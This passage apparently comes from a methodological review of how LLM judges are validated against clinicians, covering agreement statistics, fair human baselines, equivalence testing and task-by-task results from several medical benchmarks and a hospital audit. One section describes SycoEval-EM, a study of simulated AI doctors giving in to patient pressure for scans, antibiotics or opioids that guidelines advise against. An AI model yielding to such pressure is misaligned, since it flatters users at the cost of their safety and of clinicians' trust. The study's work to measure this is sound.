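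Some teams also standardise each rater's scores before calculating the ICC, by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. This removes differences in how strictly raters grade, but it also removes the evidence that a judge is too lenient or hardly uses the scale. Suppose the clinician gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 again, and the judge gives 4.7, 4.8, 4.9 and 5.0. The consistency ICC of the raw scores is about 0.20. After standardisation, the two sets are identical and every form of the ICC is 1. But with a pass mark of 4, the judge would approve all four summaries, while the clinician would approve only one.

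Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) standardised scores in this way to validate the three-model jury in MedHELM, their suite of medical benchmarks. They describe the result as absolute agreement, but the formula they give is the average-rating consistency form, and standardising removes the information needed to measure absolute agreement.

### A fair human baseline

A human baseline measures how closely clinicians agree with one another on the same outputs. It is a fair baseline for the judge only if the judge and the clinicians are compared with the same reference. Many studies instead compare the judge with the panel's consensus, but compare the clinicians only with each other in pairs. This favours the judge because a consensus is less noisy than any single clinician's scores.

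Suppose the scores of any two clinicians correlate at 0.50, and the judge, being exactly as good as one more clinician, also correlates at 0.50 with each of them. If the team averages the scores of four clinicians, their individual errors partly cancel, and the judge's correlation with the average rises to 0.63. The team could then report that the judge (0.63) outperforms clinicians (0.50), although it is no better than any of them.

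In MedHELM, Bedi and colleagues compared the jury's average ratings with the clinicians' average ratings and got an ICC of 0.47. But for the baseline they paired individual clinicians, which gave 0.43, and they concluded that the jury had exceeded clinician–clinician agreement. By the same test, BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar a text is in meaning to a reference text, also exceeds it, at 0.44. A similarity score seems unlikely to grade medical text better than a physician does, so the baseline is more plausibly too low. The jury's 95% confidence interval, 0.10 to 0.69, is also far too wide to support a claim based on so small a difference.

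Comparing the judge with each person individually avoids the problem. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable AI behaviour outside medicine, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and individual annotators, slightly below the directly comparable 0.76 between pairs of annotators. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* used the less fair comparison for its main result, but also reported that the judge's kappa with each of the five experts was between 0.66 and 0.88.

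The choice of statistic can also change which group appears to agree more. In the Rwandan study by Williams and colleagues, the average kappa was 0.53 between pairs of LLM judges and 0.32 between pairs of clinicians. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated for each whole group, reversed the order, with 0.50 for the five judges and 0.55 for the six clinicians. Williams and colleagues attribute the reversal to a few judges that disagreed with the rest; without Gemini-2.5-Pro, the judges' alpha rose by 0.04. Alpha fell to 0.37 for all eleven raters together, so raters agreed more within their own group than with the other. A team has to choose its statistic before seeing the results, because otherwise it can report whichever one it prefers.

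### Leaving one clinician out

Leave-one-out comparison tests the judge and each clinician against the same target while still using the whole panel. The team sets one clinician aside, measures how well that clinician matches the rest of the panel, and then measures how well the judge matches the same group. It repeats this for every clinician.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a formal test of whether a judge can replace a human rater. It has four steps:

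1. For each output, calculate the share of the remaining clinicians who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the clinician left out. For numerical scores, use the size of the error instead.
2. Calculate F, the share of outputs on which the judge matched the others at least as well as the left-out clinician did, and H, the share on which the clinician did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
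3. Test statistically whether F is greater than H − ε, where ε is a margin that the team allows because the judge is cheaper.
4. Repeat for each clinician and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the clinicians.

The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 outputs. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers, partly because experts are more expensive. This gives a judge the most leeway when it is compared with the most skilled raters, which is hard to defend for safety verdicts. They allow other margins if these are justified, and list the consequences of mistakes as one factor in the choice.

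The test can also pass a weak judge when one label dominates. Calderon and colleagues found this in SummEval, a general set of rated summaries in which people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small model, passed on consistency because it also gave the top score very often, even though its scores across the whole set barely correlated with people's (0.12).

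In a safety check, the test can approve a judge that never flags anything as unsafe. Suppose three clinicians each flag 10 of 100 summaries, with seven flagged by all three and three flagged by that clinician alone. Compared with any one clinician, the judge loses on the seven shared summaries, wins on the three that only that clinician flagged, and ties on the rest. H exceeds F by 0.04, well within the margin of 0.2, and the judge passes the statistical test against all three clinicians. It is then approved as a replacement despite missing every summary that the whole panel considered unsafe. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight to correct for such imbalance, and a clinical team using the test should do so.

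*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor from some of the same researchers, handles this case better. It compares an all-human panel with a mixed panel, in which the judge replaces one randomly chosen person on each output. The test resamples the outputs many times and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both panels. The judge passes if the mixed panel's alpha is no more than a small margin below the human panel's in at least 95% of the resamples. With panels of three, the default margin is 10% of the human panel's disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha).

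In the three-clinician example, the human panel's alpha is about 0.67, so the margin is about 0.03. When the judge that flags nothing replaces one of the clinicians, alpha drops to about 0.31, and the judge clearly fails. Alpha corrects for how common each label is, whereas the older test counts every easy "safe" case as a tie.

*AltRA-Test* also drops the requirement that the same people rate every output, which busy clinicians can rarely meet. There is some evidence that its verdicts are right. On an image-labelling set with known answers, the test passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. About 100 outputs are often enough, though pass-or-fail labels and small panels require more. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because the margin grows as people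 disagree more. In their simulations, a judge answering at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. The test compares the judge with a typical member of the panel, so a judge that always matches the majority can pass even if a minority of clinicians consistently disagrees with it.

### "No significant difference" is not equivalence

Many reports wrongly conclude that a judge is equivalent to clinicians because their scores did not differ significantly. A non-significant result means only that the data don't rule out a difference of zero, and a small or noisy sample rules out very little. A team could therefore make almost any judge look equivalent by testing it on fewer outputs.

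Croxford and colleagues tested whether LLM judges' scores differed systematically from physicians' and found p = 0.216 for GPT-4o without examples and p < 0.001 for o3-mini with five examples. However, o3-mini had the higher ICC (0.818, against 0.730 for GPT-4o), so significance alone would have favored the judge with the lower ICC. The test detects a shift in one direction, so a judge whose large errors go both ways can pass it. Croxford and colleagues also replaced one physician at a time with o3-mini and found no significant change in the panel's ICC, but this is only partly reassuring because one rater in seven has limited influence on it.

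To show equivalence, a team first sets bounds on the difference it would accept, then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within them. It has to set the bounds before seeing the interval, because afterwards it could choose bounds that contain it.

Williams and colleagues did this in the Rwandan study. They compared the odds that a judge would give a higher score than the clinicians, and decided in advance that the 95% interval for the odds ratio had to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. For Claude-4.1-Opus, the odds ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.08. A conventional test would have found no significant difference, because the interval includes 1. But the interval also extends below 0.8, so the result did not establish equivalence. It did not establish a meaningful difference either, so it was inconclusive.

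A two-sided equivalence test rejects a judge that is too far from the clinicians in either direction, while a one-sided test, called a non-inferiority test, checks only whether the judge is worse by more than the margin. Omar and colleagues chose the one-sided test so that a judge wouldn't fail for improving a panel's agreement. That is reasonable for agreement, where more is usually better, but average scores need bounds on both sides because leniency and harshness both cause harm.

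Because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, equivalence testing belongs next to an agreement statistic and cannot replace it.

### Intervals, repeated cases and separate criteria

Every agreement figure needs a confidence interval, especially sensitivity, which is calculated only from the unsafe outputs. If 10 of 100 test summaries are unsafe and a judge catches all 10, its sensitivity is 100%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 70%.

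Confidence intervals are too narrow if the calculation treats related outputs as independent. Five answers about the same patient share the same record and often the same difficulty, so they carry less information than answers about five patients. A common approximation of the effective sample size divides the number of outputs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of outputs per patient and r is the correlation between results for the same patient. With 100 patients, five outputs each and r = 0.5, the 500 outputs carry about as much information as 167 independent ones. A simple solution is to calculate the interval with a bootstrap that recalculates the statistic on many random resamples of whole patients instead of single outputs.

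The same problem arises when one output gets several scores. Croxford and colleagues tested their judges on 40 summaries, each scored on nine attributes, and reported an interval of 0.77 to 0.85 for o3-mini's ICC. An interval that narrow would take roughly 310 independent scores, which suggests that they pooled the attributes and treated each score as a separate case. With 40 independent scores, the same formula gives about 0.66 to 0.90. The correct width is probably between these two, because the nine scores for one summary are related but not identical.

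Pooling criteria can also inflate measured agreement. If everyone scores summaries near 5 for respectful language and near 2 for synthesis, a judge that reproduces only this difference gets a high pooled ICC, even if it cannot tell a well-synthesised summary from a poor one. Each criterion therefore needs its own agreement statistic.

Reporting agreement separately for each criterion often reveals large differences. Williams and colleagues used eleven criteria and required a judge's expected score to be within 0.2 points of the clinicians' to count as equivalent. Claude-4.1-Opus was equivalent on four criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini-2.5-Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Calderon and colleagues included photographs of skin lesions among the datasets for their alternative annotator test. The models passed on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but did worse on asymmetry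 and irregular borders. A single pass for "lesion assessment" would have hidden the models' weakness on features that doctors use to recognise melanoma.

### Why "substantial agreement" settles nothing

Reports often describe a statistic in words, usually with Landis and Koch's scale, on which a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These labels don't account for what the statistic fails to measure, how well the clinicians agree with each other or how much harm an error could do. The judge that flagged nothing had an AC1 of 0.89, which would be "almost perfect" on this scale.

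The label can also change with the statistic, so a team could choose its label by choosing which statistic to report. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* describes a pair of raters whose agreement on the same personality disorder diagnoses was moderate by kappa (0.565) and substantial by AC1 (0.757). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* states that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable and that the Landis and Koch labels are inappropriate for AC1. For o3-mini, Croxford and colleagues report an alpha of 0.68 and an AC2 of 0.83 on the same scores.

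A report of agreement is more useful when it includes the statistic, its interval and how well the clinicians agreed with one another on the same outputs. The table below lists suitable statistics for each grading format. These should be reported separately for each criterion.

| Grading format | Main statistics | Report alongside them |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Sensitivity and false-alarm rate | All four counts; kappa and AC1 together |
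| Several unordered labels, such as types of error | Kappa or alpha | F1 for each label and macro F1; a table of which labels the judge confuses |
| Pointwise, a few ordered grades | Quadratic-weighted kappa or ordinal alpha | Exact agreement and agreement within one point; average signed difference; share of outputs on the wrong side of the pass mark |
| Pointwise, a fine numerical scale | Single-rating absolute-agreement ICC | Mean absolute error; average signed difference |
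| Pairwise | Percent agreement and kappa, with ties as a separate category | The 50% agreement expected from guessing when there are no ties |
| Pointwise or pairwise, used to rank whole systems | Spearman's correlation or Kendall's tau-b across systems | Number of systems; whether the judge and the clinicians pick the same winner |
| Any format, with at least three clinicians per output | Leave-one-out comparison or *AltRA-Test* | Alpha among the clinicians; the margin and the reason for choosing it |

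## How closely judges have matched clinicians, task by task

The same judge can match clinicians closely on one task and much less closely on another. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade a hospital assistant's replies to surgical patients. The model's verdicts on whether a reply was correct had a kappa of 0.84 against physicians' verdicts. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, the same model labelled short exam answers as correct or incorrect, and its kappa was 0.60. An agreement figure applies to the judge, task and set-up that were tested, so a team cannot assume it will hold for a new task.

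### Narrow tasks

Judges have come closest to clinicians on a yes-or-no question that required almost no clinical knowledge. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated emergency consultations in which one LLM played a patient and another played the doctor. The patient kept asking for a CT scan, an antibiotic or an opioid that clinical guidelines advise against in such cases. Three judges (GPT-4o mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) decided by majority vote whether the doctor had given in. Two physicians independently rated 95 of the 1,425 conversations. Kappa was 0.957 between the judges' majority verdict and one physician, 0.936 between that verdict and the other physician, and 0.936 between the two physicians.

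On the same 95 conversations, the judges did worse when the question left more room for opinion. A refusal counted as appropriate only if the doctor addressed the patient's concern and gave a proper explanation, alternatives or advice on warning signs. For this judgement, kappa between the judges and each of the two physicians was 0.874 and 0.771, compared with 0.895 between the physicians. Another label, "avoidance", meant the doctor never gave a clear answer. One physician used it for 5 conversations and the other for 10, but the majority verdict was never "avoidance".

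Collaco and colleagues tested an LLM judge on real patients' exchanges with AIVA, Mayo Clinic's assistant. AIVA answers questions about preparing for and recovering from surgery, and should turn away other messages, such as questions about insurance. Between March and August 2026, 112 patients had 1,285 exchanges with it. Two physicians independently sorted each exchange into one of four categories: a suitable question answered well or badly, or an off-topic message handled well or badly. They then settled their differences, with a third physician's help if necessary. The judge chose the same category as the physicians for 1,196 exchanges (93.1%), with a kappa of 0.852.

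Collaco and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 94.6%, but they treat correct replies as the positive cases, so their specificity is the relevant figure for a safety check. The judge flagged 322 of the 357 replies that physicians considered wrong (90.2%) and passed the other 35. It also flagged 50 of the 928 acceptable replies, a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. In half of those 50 cases, it objected that the reply was incomplete or not specific enough.

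This judge's prompt turned the physicians' rubric into a step-by-step decision tree, with worked examples and approved clinical guidance. The team refined the prompt on 132 invented questions, for which physicians had set the correct labels, and froze it before the judge graded the patients' exchanges. The result is good evidence for this judge on this product, with some reservations. The 95% confidence interval for kappa (0.823 to 0.882) is probably too narrow, because it treats exchanges with the same patient as independent. AIVA also runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the assistant and its judge may be prone to the same errors. The main results have no human baseline, because the physicians' agreement with one another appears only in an appendix.

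Grading summaries of patient records is a broader task. On Croxford and colleagues' 40 test summaries, o3-mini's ICC with the panel of seven physicians was 0.818. The physicians' ICC with one another was 0.867, but that figure comes from the earlier study that developed the rubric and covers the full set of 200 summaries.

These two values are not comparable, so they don't show that the judge fell short of the physicians. If 0.867 is the reliability of seven physicians' averaged scores, as Croxford and colleagues' description of their method suggests, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.48 for one physician. An eighth physician of the same quality would then correlate at about 0.65 with the average of the other seven. The judge's single-rating equivalent was 0.69, so it was probably about as close to the panel as one more physician would have been. This estimate is rough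 because not every physician rated every summary.

Results varied widely between models. With the same rubric and no examples, DeepSeek-R1 reached an ICC of 0.762, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.332. In one case, physicians gave a summary a median score of 2 out of 5 for how well it synthesised the patient's history. GPT-4o gave it a 5 for grouping medical themes, while o3-mini gave it a 2 because it listed loosely grouped facts without setting priorities.

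### Broad benchmarks

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations from OpenAI, grades each response against many specific criteria, such as naming the right medicine and dose. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, who wrote the criteria for each conversation. GPT-4.1 decided whether a response met each criterion, and OpenAI compared its decisions with physicians' using macro F1. Williams and colleagues describe the result as equivalence with human experts on all 34 criteria tested. A similar macro F1 doesn't establish equivalence, so that description may be too strong.

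Criteria written for one conversation are hard to extend to others. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 14% of HealthBench's criteria can be reused. The paper's own benchmark, from Amazon, tests AI agents that book appointments, request refills and advise simulated patients. It applies the same 102 criteria to every conversation, grouped into six dimensions that are each scored from 1 to 5. The jury was Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the newest judges of any study in this section.

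Eight clinicians scored 75 of these conversations without seeing the jury's scores. Three rated the clinical dimensions, such as safety, and five rated the operational ones, such as whether the agent had completed the task. Depending on the dimension, the jury's average was within one point of the clinicians' average in 79% to 93% of conversations. Pairs of clinicians were within one point of each other 63% to 93% of the time.

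These figures may overstate how well the jury agrees with clinicians. Vatanparvar and colleagues chose the two models because they agreed best with clinicians. They also trained the clinicians in three practice rounds and reviewed the clinicians' disagreements with the jury after each round, which may have led the clinicians to apply the rubric more as the jury did.

MedHELM also uses general criteria. Its three-model jury scored responses from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The jury's ICC with clinicians was 0.47, which is at most moderate agreement. This is not evidence that the jury outperformed clinicians, because the clinicians' baseline of 0.43 is unfairly low.

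MedQADE, the benchmark in the German study, has a much fairer baseline. Its October 2026 version contains 3,800 questions from flashcards for medical students, each with answers from five LLMs. Ten physicians labelled the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. All ten reviewed the answers to a core set of 200 questions, and at least two reviewed the answers to each of the others. The agreement figures come from the 1,000 answers in the core set.

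The best of nine judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict (95% interval 0.619 to 0.754). The ten physicians had an average kappa of 0.709 when each was compared with the majority of the other nine. The judge therefore came very close to a typical physician's level of agreement, although the study did not test for equivalence. These figures exclude abstentions, which were much more common among physicians than among most of the judges.

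MedQADE also shows how much a weak baseline can improve a judge's apparent performance. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612. Both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini (0.616) would have appeared to outperform the physicians by that measure, but neither does when compared with the fairer baseline of 0.709. The team ran the judges at their lowest reasoning settings, so they might have done better at higher ones.

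### Harder cases

Judges have had more trouble with clinical reasoning. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* combined 9,217 scores by 11 physicians, drawn from seven studies, into a benchmark called GRAND-ROUNDS. The study tested eight unadapted models, which received only a prompt and the published rubric, on five tasks. The table includes three of these models and PrecepTron, a judge trained for the study. Each cell gives the percentage of scores close to the physicians' (within one point on a 0-to-5 scale, or within 10% on the other scales), followed by quadratic-weighted kappa.

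| Task and number of test items | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron | Physicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for published teaching cases (669) | 74%, 0.56 | 83%, 0.62 | 87%, 0.65 | 92%, 0.71 | 92%, 0.68 |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric (185) | 28%, 0.48 | 68%, 0.80 | 30%, 0.54 | 61%, 0.80 | 67%, 0.92 |
| Decisions about managing a patient (258) | 84%, 0.88 | 80%, 0.88 | 71%, 0.86 | 80%, 0.78 | 95%, 0.90 |
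| Consultation notes (248) | 82%, 0.81 | 78%, 0.71 | 75%, 0.58 | 81%, 0.80 | 77%, 0.83 |
| Diagnoses in a real emergency department (719) | 91%, 0.77 | 86%, 0.73 | 87%, 0.72 | 91%, 0.60 | 88%, 0.66 |

No unadapted model matched the physicians on all five tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest percentage agreement of the three models on three tasks, but on the 19-point rubric only 28% of its scores were close to the physicians'. Even the favourable results somewhat overstate how well the judges did relative to the physicians, because the team compared the judges with the physicians' final or average score but compared the physicians with one another using scores they had not yet reconciled.

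Percent agreement also understates the gap between judges and clinicians. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro had about the same percent agreement as the physicians (68% against 67%) but a lower kappa (0.80 against 0.92).

These judges' strictness changed with the task, so a hospital could not correct their scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Claude gave the diagnoses for published cases an average of 71% of the available points, while physicians gave 88%. For the emergency cases, Claude was more lenient than the physicians, giving 82% against their 78%.

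To improve on these results, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough to run on one 80 GB graphics card inside a hospital. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Each task needed physicians' scores for only 2 to 46 cases. Most scores were high, so a model could have done well in training just by giving high scores. To balance the training data, the team grouped the examples by low, middle and high scores and repeated those in the rarer groups up to five times each.

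Training raised agreement with the physicians by 4 to 15 percentage points. On the 19-point rubric, agreement rose from 46% to 61% after training on 93 responses to two cases. Without the balancing, kappa for the consultation notes was 0.51 instead of 0.72, though percent agreement was almost the same. Changing only the prompt was unreliable. Adding five scored examples lowered agreement on the consultation notes from 76% to 67%, and an automatic prompt optimiser lowered it on management decisions from 72% to 63%.

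The team concludes that PrecepTron reached the physicians' level on three of the five tasks. That is true of percent agreement, but by kappa it reached their level only on the diagnoses for published cases. In the emergency department, kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60 after fine-tuning. The 19-point rubric was tested on only four patient cases, so we know little about how PrecepTron would do on others. Because fine-tuning teaches the model one panel's preferences, a hospital whose clinicians grade differently would have to collect its own scores and train the model again.

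Croxford and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly helps weak judges. Training on physicians' scores raised Llama 3.1 8B's ICC from 0.332 to 0.560, but Mixtral 8×22B, which started at 0.733, reached only 0.746. Neither matched o3-mini, which had no such training.

In the Rwandan study by Williams and colleagues, the best judge, Claude-4.1-Opus, was equivalent to the clinicians on only 4 of 11 criteria. Gemini-2.5-Pro was too lenient on 8 criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on 8. All five judges received the full rubric and four scored examples, but no Rwandan guidelines. Williams and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' knowledge of local practice explains much of the gap, and that adding local guidelines to the prompt might narrow it.

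The clinicians in this study also had an advantage over the judges because they could discuss their scores. Two clinicians scored each response independently, then discussed any pair more than one point apart until the scores were within a point of each other. The study dropped 18 cases in which they could not agree. The average kappa of 0.32 between clinicians therefore measures their agreement after discussion. A weighted kappa that low, when the two scores for each response are at most a point apart, suggests that most responses got similar scores. If so, the clinicians were separating responses that differed little in quality, which is hard for any rater.

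### Why the results differ so much

The table below lists the main results. The statistics differ between rows, so only the last two columns within a row can be compared, and even then some baselines have the problems described above.

| Task | Judge | Format | Judge with clinicians | Clinicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the AI doctor give in? | Panel of GPT-4o mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes or no | Kappa 0.957 and 0.936 | Kappa 0.936 |
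| Replies to surgical patients | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Four categories | Kappa 0.852 | In an appendix |
| Record summaries | o3-mini | Nine attributes, mostly 1 to 5 | ICC 0.818 | ICC 0.867 |
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | Criterion met or not | Macro F1 similar to physicians' | Macro F1 |
| German exam answers | Gemini 3 Flash | Correct or incorrect | Kappa 0.694 | Kappa 0.709 |
| GRAND-ROUNDS | Best unadapted model on each task | Scales of various lengths | Weighted kappa 0.65 to 0.88 | Weighted kappa 0.66 to 0.92 |
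| MedHELM | Three-model jury | Three criteria, 1 to 5 | ICC 0.47 | ICC 0.43 |
| *PatientAgentBench* | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Six dimensions, 1 to 5 | 79% to 93% within one point | 63% to 93% within one point |
| Answers to Rwandan health workers | Five judges, on average | Eleven criteria, 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.22 | Weighted kappa 0.32 |

Much of the spread in agreement seems to come from how much clinical judgment each task leaves to the judge. In the simulated emergency consultations, the patient didn't need the scan under existing guidelines, so the judge only had to check whether the doctor ordered it. HealthBench's physicians had also decided in advance what a good answer should contain. The judges in the Rwandan study had to work out for themselves what the medical consensus was, how likely a response was to cause harm, and how severe that harm would be.

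LLM judges match clinicians more closely when the criteria are narrow, because narrow criteria leave less room for interpretation. The best evidence is Peng and colleagues' study, which kept the judges, physicians and conversations the same while changing the question. When the question changed from whether the doctor gave in to whether a refusal was appropriate, the judges' lowest kappa with a physician fell from 0.936 to 0.771. The physicians' kappa with each other fell less, from 0.936 to 0.895, so the vaguer question was harder for the judges than for the physicians.

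A yes-or-no format alone does less to improve agreement. When Collaco and colleagues reduced their four categories to "correct" and "incorrect", agreement rose only from 93.1% to 93.4%, and kappa fell slightly, from 0.852 to 0.837. The German exam answers also had two labels, yet none of the nine judges exceeded a kappa of 0.70. Long scales give raters more chances to disagree, and the 19-point rubric had the lowest percent agreement between physicians in GRAND-ROUNDS. But a binary question can be hard if it requires expert knowledge.

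Evidence is mixed on whether reference answers help judges match clinicians. Collaco and colleagues' judge had approved guidance and did well, but its prompt and task differed from those in the other studies, so we can't tell how much the guidance contributed. In Croxford and colleagues' second test, o3-mini compared each of 31 problem lists with an expert-written list of the correct diagnoses. Its ICC was 0.710, lower than the 0.818 it achieved on the record summaries without a reference. The problem lists came from a different hospital and were graded with a different rubric, so the reference probably didn't cause the drop, but it didn't guarantee a close match either. Isolating the effect of a reference would require the same judge to grade the same outputs with and without it.

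The clinicians' agreement with each other also limits how well a judge can score, because a judge cannot agree with both physicians when they disagree. A kappa of 0.69 is therefore strong on the German exam answers, where a typical physician reached 0.71 against the other nine, but it would have been poor on the question of whether the AI doctor gave in.

### When clinicians barely agree

Many people argue that a judge can replace clinicians if it agrees with them as well as they agree with one another. By that standard, the jury in *PatientAgentBench* could replace clinicians in rating how helpful a conversation was. It was within one point of the clinicians' average in 80% of cases, while pairs of clinicians were within one point of each other in only 63%.

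But a judge that never read the conversations could produce almost the same numbers. Suppose two clinicians pick scores at random from 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives every conversation a 3. The clinicians will be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time. The judge will be within one point of their average 81% of the time, because averaging pulls the scores towards the middle of the scale. The real jury almost certainly did better than this, but the two percentages can't show it. A chance-corrected statistic such as kappa would help, because it would be zero for this judge.

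The argument also doesn't account for the direction of the disagreements. On clinical safety, the jury was within one point of the clinicians in 79% of conversations, which is inside the range for pairs of clinicians, but its scores were 0.95 points lower than theirs on average. When clinicians differ in both directions, their differences partly cancel out over many conversations. A consistently stricter jury lowers the average by the same amount however many conversations it grades, so it isn't interchangeable with the clinicians.

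Vatanparvar and colleagues consider this strictness desirable because a strict jury is more likely to flag a possible problem than to miss one. The strictness would be worthwhile if the low scores went to the conversations with real problems, but the average difference doesn't show whether they did. A jury could take a point off most safe conversations and still pass one in which the agent overlooked a drug interaction. To find out, the team would need to report how often the jury also failed the conversations that clinicians failed on safety, along with the jury's false-alarm rate.

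The argument is much stronger when clinicians agree closely. With a kappa of 0.936 between physicians, a judge has to get nearly every conversation right to match them, which leaves little room for hidden errors on that question. But if clinicians agree as little as they did on helpfulness, and the reason is that they value different things, a judge could match their level of agreement and we would still know little about whose values it would apply in their place.

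## Whether using the judge changes clinical conclusions

Hospitals and developers act on a judge's grades when they choose between two systems, release a new version or block a message. Two measures relevant to these decisions cannot be calculated from an agreement score. Decision impact is how often a decision changes when the judge's verdict replaces the clinicians'. Sensitivity to harmful errors is the share of clinically harmful errors identified by clinicians that the judge also flags.

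Two judges can agree equally well with clinicians but rank two systems differently. Suppose clinicians read 100 summaries from system A and 100 from system B, and reject 10 of A's and 15 of B's. One judge flags all 10 of A's bad summaries but only 5 of B's, so it passes 90 of A's summaries and 95 of B's and ranks B higher. Another judge flags 5 of A's bad summaries and 10 of B's, so it ranks A higher, as the clinicians do. Both judges flag 15 of the 25 bad summaries and none of the good ones, so every agreement statistic across the 200 summaries is identical. These statistics also don't show whether a judge catches the most harmful errors. If 5 of the 25 bad summaries contain a dangerous dose and the rest are only incomplete, the 15 flags could include all of the dangerous ones or none.

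### Replacing the clinicians in Essen

In November 2026, Pakull and colleagues at University Hospital Essen published the most direct measurement of how using a judge affects decisions, an audit of six judges. All six were open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own machines. European data protection law restricts sending patient records to outside servers, so these are the models a German hospital could realistically use. They ranged in size from Magistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, to two versions of Qwen3-235B.

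The texts were in German and came from four sets of routine documentation that clinicians had already rated independently:

- **Pointwise:** 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports, and 97 summaries of nursing records, scored on up to ten criteria.
- **Pairwise:** 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by Qwen3-235B. Four clinicians compared each pair on five criteria.
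- **Pass or fail:** 710 passages from letters that explain a tumour board's recommendations to cancer patients. A passage counted as harmful if either of two oncologists found a major or critical error in it.

For each format, the team took a judge that had matched the experts well and calculated what would have changed if it had replaced them.

| Format | Judge | What changed | Share | 95% interval |
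|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | gpt-oss-120b | The rating category | 57.2% | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Pairwise | gpt-oss-120b | The winner | 41.7% | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Pass or fail | Qwen3-235B Instruct | Major or critical errors missed | 10% | 5% to 18% |

Most of the pointwise changes for a given criterion went in the same direction. On the report summaries, the judge scored succinctness 1.31 points higher than the clinicians and accuracy 0.66 points higher. On the nursing summaries, it scored thoroughness 1.05 points lower. A hospital could not correct the judge's scores with one adjustment per criterion, because the judge overrated the usefulness of the report summaries and underrated that of the nursing summaries. Inflated accuracy scores are the most dangerous of these errors because they make a summary with factual errors look safe.

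In the pairwise format, replacing the clinicians with the judge changed 73 of the 175 verdicts (35 pairs, each compared on five criteria). The clinicians had declared 14 ties, and the judge picked a winner in all of them. The other 59 changes reversed the clinicians' choice, mostly in favour of the model's summary, which fits the preference for model-written text that all six judges showed.

How much these reversals matter depends on what a hospital wants to know. The clinicians preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of verdicts, and the judge preferred it in 66.3%, so both favor the human-written summaries overall. But a hospital deciding whether the model is close enough to its physicians to take over the drafting could reach different conclusions, because the model won about one comparison in fourteen according to the clinicians and one in three according to the judge.

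The true miss rate is probably higher than 10%, because the team chose this judge and prompt for their high recall (sensitivity) and then reported recall on the same passages. Recall ranged from 13% to 90% across all models and prompts, so a hospital using the worst combination would have missed 87% of the errors.

Pakull and colleagues conclude that such judges may help rank model versions or pick out texts for clinicians to check, but should not work unsupervised. The audit covers only one hospital and does not include closed commercial models, which might do better.

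### Why the judge that caught the most errors agreed least

Qwen3-235B Instruct had the highest recall in the Essen audit but the lowest chance-corrected agreement (AC1 of 0.52, compared with a median of about 0.84 across judges and prompts). Pakull and colleagues attribute the low agreement to false alarms.

When most passages are harmless, false alarms lower AC1 far more than missed harmful passages do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages are harmful. A judge that flags 90 of them and 300 harmless passages has an AC1 of 0.51, while one that flags only 20 harmful passages and 10 harmless ones has an AC1 of 0.90.

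The cautious judge is the better safety check, but clinicians would have to read 390 flagged passages to find 90 errors.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested judges on correct and faulty versions of the same runs by AI agents, which look up results and place orders in a simulated patient record. The study made 416 faulty versions by copying correct runs and inserting one known error into each copy, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped blood test. It scored each judge by the share of faulty copies it flagged minus the share of correct originals it flagged, so that a judge that flagged everything would score zero.

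Six open-weight judges flagged 56% of the correct runs when they received only the agent's final answer, and their average score was about zero. When they received the agent's actions, its reasoning and the record's responses, the average rose to 0.75, and the best two judges reached 0.81. Even so, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would point to a faulty run if 1% of an agent's runs were faulty, and 63% would if 5% were faulty.

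A judge can also detect most errors but miss some of the most harmful ones. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, flagged 78% of the inserted errors but missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. Gemma 3, the general-purpose model of the same size, missed none of the overdoses. Validation therefore needs to measure sensitivity separately for each level of harm.

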